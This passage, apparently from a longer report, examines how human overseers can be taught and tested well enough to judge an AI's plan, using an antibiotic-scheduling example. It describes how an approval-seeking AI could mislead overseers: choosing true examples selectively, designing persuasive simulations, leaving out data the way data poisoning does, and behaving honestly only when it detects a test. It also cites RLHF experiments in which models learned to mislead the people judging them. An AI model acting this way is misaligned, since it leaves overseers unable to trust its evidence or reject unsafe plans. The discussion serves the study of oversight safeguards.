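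But a test like this says very little about rare dangers. Suppose one case in 1,000 involves an unusual mutation that makes the treatment backfire. The chance that 60 random cases include at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.999^{60} \approx 0.058$$

or about 6%. The other 94% of the time, she would never see one, and her perfect score would be no evidence that she could recognise it. For a 95% chance of including even one, the test would need about 3,000 cases. At two minutes each, that would take her 100 hours.

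Random cases are also poor at exposing shortcuts. If the physician has learned a crude rule that gives the same answer as the concept 99% of the time, she still has a 55% chance of a perfect score on 60 random cases. If the tester instead picks ten cases where the rule and the concept disagree, the physician will get all ten wrong.

Retakes also weaken the result. An overseer who is wrong 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 60 out of 60. If she can try five times, with fresh cases each time, her chance of passing at least once is 21%. An organisation under pressure to approve a plan would be tempted to allow retakes, so the test record should include every failed attempt.

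### Who should choose the cases

The AI that proposes the plan should not write the test, because it knows which cases its lesson prepares people for. If its course on collateral sensitivity leaves out cross-resistance, its test probably will too, and a physician could get full marks without having learned about it.

Someone independent could draw some cases at random from hospital records to estimate how often she errs in ordinary work. An adversary, whose job is to make her fail, should choose the rest. King recommends *severe* tests, which expose the specific ways a claim could be wrong. For the antibiotic schedule, the adversary might write pairs of cases that differ in one fact. In one pair, the main species on the ward changes from *Pseudomonas* to *Acinetobacter*, and the right decision changes with it. In another, only the hospital's city changes, so her decision should stay the same.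 The set also needs sound plans, or an overseer who rejects everything would pass.

Every question should bear on the decision. The physician could answer 20 questions about the structure of bacterial pumps without showing that she can tell a safe ward from a dangerous one. If the tester splits the 60 cases evenly between random ones and ones of the known dangerous kind, a perfect score bounds her error rate at about 10% on each kind. Using 60 random cases would give a tighter bound for ordinary work, but far less information about the cases that could kill patients.

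The tester should also fix the cases and the pass mark before the lesson begins. Heck (2026) similarly argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientists can uncover false beliefs about what they understand by using preregistration, a public record of their plans and predictions made in advance.

Adversaries can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Random sampling can reveal dangers that nobody imagined, but only if they are fairly common. Both methods will probably miss a danger that is rare and that nobody has imagined. An AI might help people think of more such dangers, though King warns that two judges who learned from the same literature may make the same mistakes. A second AI trained on much the same data as the one that proposed the plan could miss the same dangers.

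### Is prediction the same as understanding?

Many philosophers and scientists would object that a person can predict well without understanding anything. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. They argue that scientists would find it enormously useful but would still want to know how it arrives at its predictions. They describe AlphaFold as such an oracle, since its predictions don't by themselves give chemists principles to apply elsewhere. An overseer who passed a test by consulting an oracle would only be repeating its answers. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes the same distinction between knowledge, which people can get from testimony, and understanding, which requires them to grasp something themselves. This is one reason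 to insist that learners take the test unaided.

A harder case is someone who predicts well without help but for the wrong reason. A person who has watched a barometer for years can forecast storms from it, but if she also believes that pushing the needle down would bring on rain, she doesn't understand the weather. Ylikoski holds that understanding something means knowing what depends on what, and that people show it by answering questions about what would happen if things were different. Prediction is only one sign of this ability, along with controlling, repairing or explaining the thing.

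The objection is right about tests made up only of ordinary cases, but a tester can also ask about interventions, such as what would happen if the hospital stopped the first drug a week earlier or if the bacteria had a different mutation. The barometer watcher would fail questions like these. Krenn and colleagues also use a criterion from the philosophers de Regt and Dieks, who hold that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A tester can check for this by asking the physician, without software to work it out, whether resistance will rise or fall on a ward.

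*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises the concern that AI will produce theories that predict accurately but that scientists can't argue about, extend or recognise as having failed. Hard cases can test whether an overseer knows when a concept fails. They test less well whether she could extend it or defend it to a sceptical colleague, and science needs people who can do both. But an overseer who gets the ordinary cases, the hard cases and the interventions right has most of what she needs to judge a single plan, whether or not she meets a philosopher's definition of understanding.

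*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers the opposite worry, that waiting for human understanding would only slow progress, because some discoveries may rest on mathematics that AI systems can explain to each other but not to people. It answers that people would still need explanations to direct the research, even if accuracy were assured by other means. An overseer usually doesn't have that assurance of accuracy.

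### Teaching as a test of the machine

The result of a lesson is also evidence of whether the teacher understands the concept. Krenn and colleagues propose a *Scientific Understanding Test*, in which a human or a machine explains a theory and its consequences to a human student. A referee then examines the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations across a range of contexts, Krenn and colleagues would credit the teacher with scientific understanding. When they wrote, they had found no machine that reached this level on its own.

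Krenn and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the explanation is true, so a teacher and a student could pass the test by giving equally good accounts of a false theory. This gap matters for oversight. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a machine might have found a real regularity and still be a bad teacher, as many human experts are. Krenn and colleagues, by contrast, believe that a machine that truly understands something can always explain it, no matter how far it is beyond what experts know.

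King's version adds the missing check that the concept is real. An AI's discovery passes if the scientists it has taught can solve problems, make correct predictions or design experiments that were beyond them before. In one of Krenn and colleagues' examples, a computer search for new experiments in quantum optics found a set-up with much more entanglement (a quantum link between particles) than anyone expected. The researchers worked out the principle behind the set-up and can now apply that principle without the computer. This is evidence that the concept is real and that people have understood it, but it doesn't show that the machine could teach, because people worked out the explanation themselves.

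## When does a simplified lesson mislead?

An overseer can pass every test on a partly false lesson, as long as the test cases avoid the false part. Teachers often use such lessons. The biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart discussed them in *The Collapse of Chaos* (1994), and the name *lie-to-children* became better known through *The Science of Discworld*, which they wrote with the novelist Terry Pratchett. The Discworld & Terry Pratchett Wiki's *Lies-To-Children* quotes a definition of the term as a false statement that "nevertheless leads the child's mind towards a more accurate explanation". The teacher usually doesn't mean to deceive. Cohen and Stewart argued that any description a human mind can grasp is a lie-to-children of some kind.

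A standard example is the planetary picture of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. According to quantum mechanics, electrons have no such paths, only probabilities of turning up in different places. The picture still helps pupils count the electrons in each shell and see why a sodium atom loses an electron to a chlorine atom, but it would not help them work out why a water molecule is bent.

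Kastens and Chayes (2011), in *Telling Lies to Children*, warn that pupils may see through a false simplification, or may have to unlearn it later, which makes the next teacher's job harder. They want the teacher to know the truth and have a way to lead pupils to it. There is usually time for that at school, but an overseer may have to vote on an AI's plan straight after the first lesson, with no later course to correct what that lesson got wrong.

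### Can a falsehood help someone understand?

Some philosophers think falsehoods can be more than a stopgap. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, defends models that are inaccurate in ways that reveal something about the world. One of her examples is the ideal gas law, which physicists can derive by assuming that gas molecules do not attract or repel one another. Real molecules do, and the *virial equation* corrects for this:

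$$\frac{pV}{NkT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $N$ the number of molecules, $T$ the temperature and $k$ a constant of nature. $B$ accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, $C$ for interactions among three, and so on. Without these corrections, the right-hand side is 1, which is the ideal gas law. Scientists still use the simple law although they have the better equation. Elgin thinks they are right to, because a reader who sees the extra terms will assume those terms matter.

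She also argues that detail can hide a pattern. The same two equations describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, whether the animals are foxes and rabbits or starfish and molluscs. A separate, accurate account of each pair of species would obscure what they have in common. But she accepts that an inaccuracy useful for one purpose can mislead for another.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, reply that the false part is only a convenience. Someone who worked through the virial equation would also learn, with more effort, that interactions between molecules hardly matter in a hot, thin gas. Leaving the interactions out of the simple law is justified only because the correction terms are tiny. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, agrees with Elgin. She argues that if accuracy were all that mattered, scientists would replace their simplified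 explanations with more accurate ones whenever they could, and they often don't.

Both sides of this dispute agree that an explanation has to be accurate in some respects, so an overseer doesn't need to settle it. She does need to know where a simplification stops being harmless. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, the ideal gas law is wrong by about half a percent at atmospheric pressure. At 50 atmospheres, it underestimates how much gas a cylinder holds by roughly 30%. An engineer who used it to plan for a leak from that cylinder would prepare for too little gas.

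### Simplifications that get in the way later

Some of the best-known evidence that simple lessons can obstruct later learning comes from medical students. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes students who learned about blood flow by comparing vessels to household plumbing. In rigid pipes under steady pressure, resistance is the main thing opposing the flow, and it depends mostly on the width of the pipe. Blood vessels stretch, and the heart has to accelerate the blood with every beat, so two further effects oppose the flow. Students often ignored these effects or reinterpreted them as kinds of resistance, even though they knew that blood vessels are flexible.

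When a heart fails, it does so because of how its muscle is activated, and it enlarges as a consequence. In a more serious error, many students believed that the heart fails because its muscle fibres become overstretched. Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991), in *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*, trace part of the mistake to the common practice of teaching skeletal muscle first because it is simpler. Skeletal muscle fibres always work at full activation, so students who start there have no reason to think about activation when they get to the heart.

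Such errors can affect treatment. One student in their research reasoned that vomiting removes acid and diarrhoea removes base, so a patient is better off having both at once. Having both would almost certainly make the patient's dehydration worse.

The two papers give better evidence of how students go wrong than of how often they do. The 1988 paper calls the misconceptions common, but the detailed results are in other publications. Students also invented some of the bad analogies themselves. To measure how much harm the simple lessons did, researchers would have to compare these students with others who were taught the complications from the start.

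The psychologist Michelene Chi distinguishes three levels of misconception. The simplest is a *false belief*, such as the idea that all blood vessels have valves, when only veins do. A flawed *mental model* is harder to correct, because its parts support one another. Some students, for example, think blood travels in a single loop, when the heart pumps it round two loops. At the third level, people put something in the wrong category. They may think one component directly causes diffusion, when it emerges from many molecules moving at the same time.

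Södervik, Mikkilä-Erdmann and Chi followed 119 Finnish medical students in *Conceptual change challenges in medicine during professional development*. A six-week course on the heart and circulation cut the number with false beliefs from 24 to 12, but the number with flawed mental models only from 37 to 33. In the second year, three students still had flawed models, while 38 had false beliefs. The second-year questions were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They suggest that students can keep a flawed model after a course but lose it later, and that false beliefs may return after being corrected. The study did not establish whether simplified teaching had caused the errors.

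In the third year, 31 of the students tried to diagnose a patient with a blood clot in the lung. Nine of the 15 without earlier misconceptions got it right, compared with five of the 16 with them. With so few students, the difference could be due to chance. *Misconceptions Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow* reviews a dispute among researchers over whether misconceptions are coherent theories or loose fragments of knowledge. The single loop looks like a theory, while false beliefs that come and go look more like fragments.

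An overseer's course is more likely to last six weeks than two years, so if the first lesson gives her a flawed model of a concept, she may well still have it when she votes on the AI's plan.

### The same-verdict criterion

A lesson for an overseer doesn't have to be true in every detail, but it has to lead to the right decisions. That suggests a criterion: a simplification is acceptable for a decision if replacing it with the fuller account would not change the verdict on any plan the overseer is likely to face. In symbols,

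$$V_{\text{simple}}(p) = V_{\text{full}}(p) \quad \text{for every such plan } p$$

where $V$ is the verdict she would reach after each version of the lesson. "Likely" should be read generously. If a wrong verdict could kill many people, even an improbable plan belongs on the list.

*Educational Falsehoods* (Lepoutre, 2025) recounts how scientists in the 1980s found severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica. A famous satellite image grouped the measurements into bands of colour, which made the thinning look like a hole with a sharp edge. A minister who believed in a literal hole would still have voted to phase out the chemicals responsible, so the simplification was acceptable for that decision. But the same minister might have given bad advice about sunburn to people living outside the supposed edge.

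Whether a detail can change a verdict also depends on what the overseer values. Lepoutre cites the example of a medicine that contains gelatin, which matters to a strict vegetarian but might not matter to another overseer.

In the antibiotic example, the tempting simplification is that resistance to one drug means vulnerability to another. The table compares the verdicts a physician would reach using this rule with those the physician would reach using the findings on ciprofloxacin and gentamicin.

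| Plan | With the simple rule | With the fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to gentamicin on every ward where ciprofloxacin resistance appears | Approve | Amend, because of *Acinetobacter* |
| Switch only on a few *Pseudomonas* wards, test isolates first and review the results | Approve | Approve |
| Avoid gentamicin on *Acinetobacter* wards once ciprofloxacin resistance appears | Reject | Approve |

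The rule fails for the first and third plans, so it would make her approve a dangerous plan and reject a sensible one. With a slightly longer lesson, that the effect depends on the species, she would judge all three correctly. It could still mislead her about *E. coli*, where the effect depends on which mutations the bacteria carry.

She wouldn't need to know about mutations if the plan required a laboratory to test each patient's bacteria before switching drugs, because the test would catch the exceptions. How simple a lesson can be therefore depends partly on the plan's safeguards. If reviewers can't learn the fuller account in time, they may be able to ask for a plan that relies less on it.

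### Who has the fuller account?

The overseer can't apply this criterion herself. Checking whether the fuller account would change a verdict requires that account, and she is taking the lesson because she doesn't have it. Microbiologists could fill in the table above, but perhaps only the AI could fill in one for a superhuman plan. And if Cohen and Stewart are right, the fuller account is itself a simplification, so a lesson can pass only by comparison with the best account available.

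A simplified lesson can also mislead when the range of the AI's plans changes. A lesson that worked for last year's drug schedules might fail once the AI starts proposing to switch drugs much earlier, because the effect of one drug on another can reverse as resistance develops.

Some signs that a simplified lesson may mislead are visible without the fuller account. Feltovich and colleagues list features that make people likely to oversimplify a concept, such as rules that hold only under certain conditions, processes that change over time, and causes that interact. Collateral sensitivity has all three. Such a concept warrants a longer lesson and harder test cases, even before anyone knows exactly where the short version fails.

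The most natural remedy is to say where a lesson breaks down. In a 1986 lecture, the computer scientist Gerald Sussman told his students that the usual formula for a resistor, $V = IR$, is only approximately true, because with enough current the resistor "goes boom". This warning is useful because it names the condition under which the formula fails. Gray and Holyoak (2021) discuss a classroom analogy between a cell and a restaurant kitchen, in which the cooks stand for the parts that make proteins. They point out that kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, but this warning is less useful because few students would have thought they did. They also note that the analogy leaves out how a cell regulates which genes it uses, which students could easily miss.

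People may forget even good warnings. Spiro and colleagues found that when teachers and textbooks explained the limits of an analogy, students tended to remember the analogy and forget the limits. They propose adding more analogies, each chosen to correct what an earlier one gets wrong. For antibiotics, a teacher could present *Pseudomonas* and *Acinetobacter* side by side from the start, so that the physician never learns the rule without its exception. Printing the exceptions on her voting form would also help, because she wouldn't have to remember them.

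Labelling a lesson as simplified is easier, and it is honest. Lepoutre distinguishes falsehoods that a speaker openly presents as simplifications from those that the audience takes to be true. An overseer who knows that a lesson is simplified can at least ask what it leaves out. But she can't tell from the label alone which part to doubt, and if every lesson has the same label, she will probably stop noticing it.

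An expert with fuller knowledge can also check the lesson. One plan on which the simplified and fuller accounts disagree is enough to send the lesson back. But reading the lesson and finding it reasonable isn't a sufficient check. Södervik and colleagues observe that medical teachers are often unaware of what their students misunderstand. It is better for the expert and the newly taught overseer to judge the same plans separately and then compare their verdicts.

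Experts can also share the error. Spiro and colleagues found the overstretched-heart explanation in popular medical textbooks and among practising physicians, any of whom might have approved a lesson that repeated it. Choosing checkers who trained in different fields or who work from the original experiments would help.

When no person has the fuller account, the overseer can still ask for one more layer of detail and see whether her verdict changes. Physicists can similarly decide how many terms of the virial equation to keep. In the antibiotic case, adding the species changed the verdict on the original schedule, and adding the mutations or the timing could change it for other schedules. If another layer makes no difference, she has some reason to trust the lesson, but the layer after that could still change her mind.

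## How can teaching be told from manipulation?

The textbook writers who misled medical students about heart failure had nothing to gain from the mistake. An AI that teaches an overseer about its own plan may have something to gain from misleading her. If its developers trained it to produce plans that people approve, or if it needs approval to reach some other goal, the lesson that serves it best is the one that gets her to approve the plan. It may be able to give that lesson without saying anything false.

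### Why true examples can mislead

Learners draw conclusions from a teacher's choice of examples as well as from the examples themselves. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two linked rules. In simple form, they are

$$P_T(d \mid h) \propto P_L(h \mid d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_L(h \mid d) \propto P_T(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $h$ is a concept and $d$ is a set of examples. Under the first rule, the teacher tends to show the examples that make the learner believe the true concept most strongly. Under the second, the learner starts from her earlier belief, $P(h)$, and adjusts it according to how likely a helpful teacher would be to show these examples if $h$ were true. In three experiments where people played teacher and learner, their choices fitted the model well.

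Suppose a physician thinks it equally likely that a switch to gentamicin never backfires and that it backfires in half of all cases. She then sees three real cases in which the switch worked. If a computer drew them at random, her confidence that it never backfires should rise from 50% to 89%, because three successes in a row would have only a one-in-eight chance if half of all cases backfired. If a helpful expert chose them, the physician should be almost certain, since the expert would have included a failure had there been any. But if the teacher would have shown her three successes either way, her confidence should stay at 50%. The right conclusion from the same three cases depends on why the teacher chose them, which the physician can't see.

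Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, found that even preschoolers reason this way. They gave 85 children a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection. In one group, an adult said she would show how the toy worked, then made it squeak. Left alone with the toy, these children found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions, compared with 1.15 for children who had seen no demonstration and 1.2 for children who saw an adult set off the squeak by accident. In a fourth group, the adult gave the same lesson but then immediately broke off, saying she had forgotten to do something. These children found 1.3, presumably because they could no longer assume that she had shown them everything.

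The children were preschoolers, but anyone who trusts a teacher could reasonably make the same inference. If a course on collateral sensitivity leaves out cross-resistance, a trusting physician will take the omission as evidence that there is nothing more to find. Her colleagues may do the same. In a second experiment, children explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing one teach another adult.

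### Winning approval without lying

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a teacher can sway even an overseer who reasons perfectly and knows that the teacher wants her approval. Its example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge. The argument applies equally to an AI with a plan.

Suppose the overseer thinks a plan has a 30% chance of being safe, and approves plans that are at least 50% likely to be safe. Without further evidence, she rejects it. The AI offers to run a simulation and explains exactly how it works. Safe plans always pass, and unsafe plans pass three times in seven. If the plan fails, she knows it is unsafe. If it passes, the chance that it is safe is

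$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

which is just enough for approval. The plan passes 60% of the time. Over 100 such plans, the results would be as follows.

| Evidence | Plans approved | Unsafe plans approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Simulation designed by the AI | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Simulation that catches every unsafe plan | 30 | 0 | 100 |

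The AI gets twice as many plans approved as it would under a thorough test, and half of the approved plans are unsafe. The overseer reasons correctly, but she is right no more often than if she had seen no evidence and rejected every plan. Probability theory requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30% she started with. The AI meets this requirement by making her certain about the plans she would have rejected anyway and barely convinced about the rest.

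The overseer can limit the damage by demanding more certainty before she approves a plan. If her prior belief that a plan is safe is $p$ and her threshold for approval is $t$, the AI can win approval at most $p/t$ of the time, and a share $1-t$ of the approved plans will be unsafe. With a threshold of 90%, she would approve 33 plans in 100, about three of them unsafe, so the AI still gains a little. An economic model by Robertson similarly finds that a prosecutor benefits from persuasion even when the judge has an extreme dread of convicting the innocent, provided that the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that dread. This suggests that the overseer should keep her threshold secret. An AI that guesses too low will design evidence that fails to convince her, so it has a reason to give her more than the minimum.

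An auditor could not detect the problem from approval rates alone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an outsider who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If a zealous prosecutor designed every investigation, half of the convicted defendants were guilty and all of the acquitted ones were innocent, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. With thorough investigations, the same conviction rate would mean that 40% of all defendants were guilty.

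The model assumes that the overseer knows what could go wrong and can work out what each result means. A commenter on a LessWrong forum post, also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, doubts that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most real cases. An overseer who is still learning the concept can't, and may have to rely on the AI for the list. If the AI leaves *Acinetobacter* off, she could think a pass makes the plan 95% likely to be safe when the true figure is 50%. The 60% limit applies only to an overseer who can interpret the evidence without the AI's help.

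### A teacher and an attacker solve the same problem

Computer scientists know this danger as *data poisoning*, in which an attacker changes the data that a system learns from. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, showed that the attacker's problem is machine teaching with a different goal:

$$\min_{D}\; R_A(\hat\theta) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat\theta = \text{Learn}(D)$$

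As in the formula for an honest lesson, $\hat\theta$ is what the learner believes after seeing the data $D$. But $R_A$ measures how far that belief is from what the attacker wants, and $E_A$ measures how much the attacker had to change the original data, $D_0$. Any advance that helps an honest teacher find the best examples should help a dishonest one equally.

In one demonstration, Mei and Zhu used records of how many days a year Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen between 1900 and 2000. A standard trend line falls by about one day per decade, a sign of warming. The attacker wants a flat line. If large changes to any single year are penalized heavily, the best attack adjusts every year slightly. If only the total change matters, the best attack alters only the last year, by a large amount. Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts could look for tampering where it would have the most effect, such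 as at the ends of a record. That would catch the second attack more easily than the first.

An attacker in this framework can also be limited to adding or removing a certain number of items, so an attack need not involve false data. In the laboratory results on ciprofloxacin and gentamicin, 44% of the *Pseudomonas* and *Acinetobacter* lineages combined became more vulnerable. A teacher who drops the *Acinetobacter* results can truthfully report that 89% of the remaining lineages did, and a fact-checker who verified every remaining record would find no errors.

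### Experiments on misleading explanations

A system can learn to mislead without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models this way, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output after this training than before it, although the output was hardly more often correct. On tasks where the models were wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong output that people accepted rose by 24 points for answers and 18 points for programs.

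The question-answering model had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few simple tests people tended to try. The models had seven billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and the judges were short of time. The result shows that ordinary training for approval is enough to produce this behaviour, but not how often current systems behave this way.

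A false claim is more convincing with an explanation than without one. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) asked 589 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after feedback from an AI. Adding an explanation raised belief by a further 0.32 points when the AI wrongly labelled a false headline as true, and lowered it by a further 0.72 when the AI wrongly labelled a true headline as false. Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who already believes a true headline has little room to move when an honest AI confirms it.

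People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Explanations whose conclusion didn't follow from their premises were less persuasive for false headlines, so checking the logic offers some protection. That check would not have helped with the *Acinetobacter* omission, where the logic was sound but the evidence was incomplete.

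Larger studies of persuasion suggest that teaching and persuading look alike to the learner. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Supplying facts and evidence, as a good teacher does, was more persuasive than moral appeals or storytelling. But as the models became more persuasive, they tended to become less accurate. In the conditions designed for maximum persuasion, 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more convincing. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, and accuracy fell as that number grew.

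Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. In the first study, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these two changes is small enough to be chance. Participants rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it, with stronger arguments and no more bias. An overseer's impression that she has learned a lot from a fair-minded teacher is therefore little protection against manipulation.

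In a later study, the team instructed the model to use only accurate arguments. The effect of arguing in favour fell to 4.6 points, while the effect of arguing against stayed at about 11. Such an instruction therefore helps if it can be enforced. But about 6% of the checkable claims were still false, compared with 23% without the instruction, and the conversations still increased people's belief in theories that were nearly all false.

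None of these people were overseers, and few had much at stake. A sales assistant is the closest comparison to a teacher that gains from the learner's decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose among five books, and the share who picked a sponsored one ranged from 22% to 61% depending on the condition (chance would give 20%). Experts may be harder to persuade, but they would also face better persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now beats even skilled human persuaders who have had time to prepare and a large cash incentive.

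### What counts as manipulation?

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and a hospital board would look for different things depending on whose account it followed.

The board could judge a lesson by using held-out cases to test whether the overseer has become better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. But defining manipulation as failure on this test would be too broad, because it would condemn the textbook writers who passed on the wrong explanation of heart failure in good faith.

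Teaching is usually distinguished from manipulation by intent. In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle described manipulators as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulators themselves think those should be. But nobody intended the models in the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues to mislead, and it is unclear whether the models had intentions at all. The researchers also tried a detector that reads a network's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on the models trained for approval. A board that inspected its AI for bad intentions might therefore find none even if the AI's teaching was misleading.

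Other accounts look at the method of influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) hold that manipulation works through hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. On this view, the board should require the AI to disclose how it chose its examples. Disclosure would be useful, but it would not stop the AI that designed its own simulation, because that AI disclosed everything and appealed only to the overseer's reason.

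Outcome, intent and method can therefore each be good or bad regardless of the other two. The model that Costello's team restricted to accurate arguments used a mostly honest method for a misleading purpose. An AI that seeks only approval, but happens to have a safe plan, might teach the overseer everything relevant and leave her much better informed.

Michael Klenk's (2022) account of manipulation may fit an approval-seeking AI best. He argues that manipulators are careless about whether their influence reveals to people the reasons that bear on their decision. Training for approval fits this description, since it strengthens whatever wins approval, whether or not that helps anyone see a reason. The board can apply this idea without knowing the AI's intentions, by asking whether the AI would have given the same lesson if the plan had been unsafe. If so, the lesson is no evidence of safety,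 just as three successful cases were no evidence when the teacher would have shown them anyway. Engineers could test this by giving the AI plans with planted faults and checking whether its lessons help overseers find them. However, a capable AI might recognise the test and teach honestly only during the test.

### Safeguards on the teacher

#### Separating the teacher from the planner

The most obvious safeguard is to use a separate teaching system that gains nothing if the plan is approved. This removes the motive to manipulate only if the two systems stay separate. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank whose reports are sometimes honest and sometimes dictated by a political leader, and readers can't tell which. The same can happen to a teacher. Suppose an independent teacher catches every unsafe plan, but the planner sometimes controls it and makes it declare the plan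 safe. If that happens one time in ten, the teacher's declaration raises the probability that a plan is safe from the same 30% to 81%. If it happens three times in seven, the declaration raises it only to 50%, the same probability the overseer reached after the AI's own simulation.

The planner may be able to manipulate the lesson without controlling the teacher. If the teacher learns about the plan only from records that the planner supplies, the planner can leave out the *Acinetobacter* results before the teacher writes the lesson. To find those results, the teacher would need its own access to the laboratory.

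#### Rewarding test scores instead of approval

Developers could reward the teacher for how well the overseer predicts results. In support of this, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is the best policy for a sender whose payoff is a *convex* function of the receiver's belief. The graph of such a function curves upwards, so the sender does better on average when the receiver is close to certain than when the receiver is unsure.

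Suppose the teacher earns one point minus the square of the overseer's error. If she has no evidence and forecasts a 30% chance that the plan is safe, the teacher earns 0.79 points on average. It averages 0.85 with the simulation that passes three in seven unsafe plans, and earns 1 with full disclosure. But if the teacher still values an approval at more than half a point, it again does better with the misleading simulation.

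A teacher rewarded for scores may also teach to the test. The 2024 experiment rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, and the model learned to write incorrect programs that passed people's own tests. An overseer could similarly learn tricks that work only on the exam. The examiners would have to keep the cases secret and change them often. They would also have to use past plans with known results, because nobody finds out whether a rejected plan would have been safe.

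#### Rival teachers

A second AI could try to show the overseer what the first one left out. Costello and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this. After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy, they had another copy of the model rebut the false claims. In the first study, belief in the conspiracy then fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before those conversations.

However, participants also learned at that point that the first conversation had misled them. An overseer with two rival teachers doesn't know which one to distrust, and the models were about equally persuasive in both directions. If the rival gains when plans are rejected, it will find something alarming in every plan. If both rivals have the same blind spot, their agreement will falsely reassure her. Rivals are most useful when they have to give her something she can check, such as a particular ward where the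 plan would do harm, because she can then settle the dispute with the ward's records instead of choosing the better speaker.

#### Questions chosen by the learner

If the overseer decides what to ask, the teacher has less control over what she sees. She could draw three cases at random from the full record. If all three were successes, they would justify the 89% confidence that cases picked by the AI could not. Telling her that the lesson is incomplete may help too, as the interruption did for the preschoolers.

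The weakness is that she can't ask about what she has never heard of, and her first questions will probably come from the lesson itself. Asking the same AI may make matters worse, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from one. She would do better to answer her questions using data or laboratory tests.

#### Lessons fixed before the plan is seen

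Finally, the board could require the teacher to write its lesson before seeing the plan, so that it can't steer the overseer away from that plan's particular weakness. But the prosecutor in the original example also chooses the investigation before anyone knows whether the defendant is guilty, and still wins twice as many convictions as a thorough investigation would produce. An AI that knows roughly what it will propose can slant a general course in the same way.

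An AI that has seen the lesson can also tailor its plan to what the lesson leaves out. To prevent that, the board could have the planner seal its plan first, then have a separate teacher prepare the lesson without reading the plan. The teacher would then have to guess which concepts the overseer will need. For antibiotics, a good course on resistance would probably cover them. But a superhuman plan may depend on a concept that no general course covers, and then someone has to open the plan to find out what to teach.

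## How fast can adults learn expert concepts?

After someone identifies the concept a plan depends on, the overseer still has to learn it, and a hospital board might give her only a few weeks. Several training programmes have brought beginners up to the level of experienced people on particular tasks within weeks, and a few have done so within hours, although research on expertise seems to suggest that the overseer would need years.

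### Years of practice

Chess is the best-known baseline. In a survey of players in Argentina by Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet, every master had practised for at least 3,000 hours and some for about 30,000, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice*. In a survey of 104 players described by Mempowered, a website about memory and learning, masters had needed about 11,000 hours on average, and some other players had practised for more than 20,000 hours without becoming masters. Hambrick notes in *Expertise* that even Magnus Carlsen took around five years of serious play to become a grandmaster.

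Much of that time goes into learning patterns. Psychologists usually estimate that a chess master remembers about 50,000 *chunks*, groups of pieces the player recognises at a glance. Over 11,000 hours, that is four or five chunks an hour. An overseer who needs one concept to judge one plan has only a tiny fraction as much to learn, so she can reasonably hope to learn it in less time than it takes to become a chess master.

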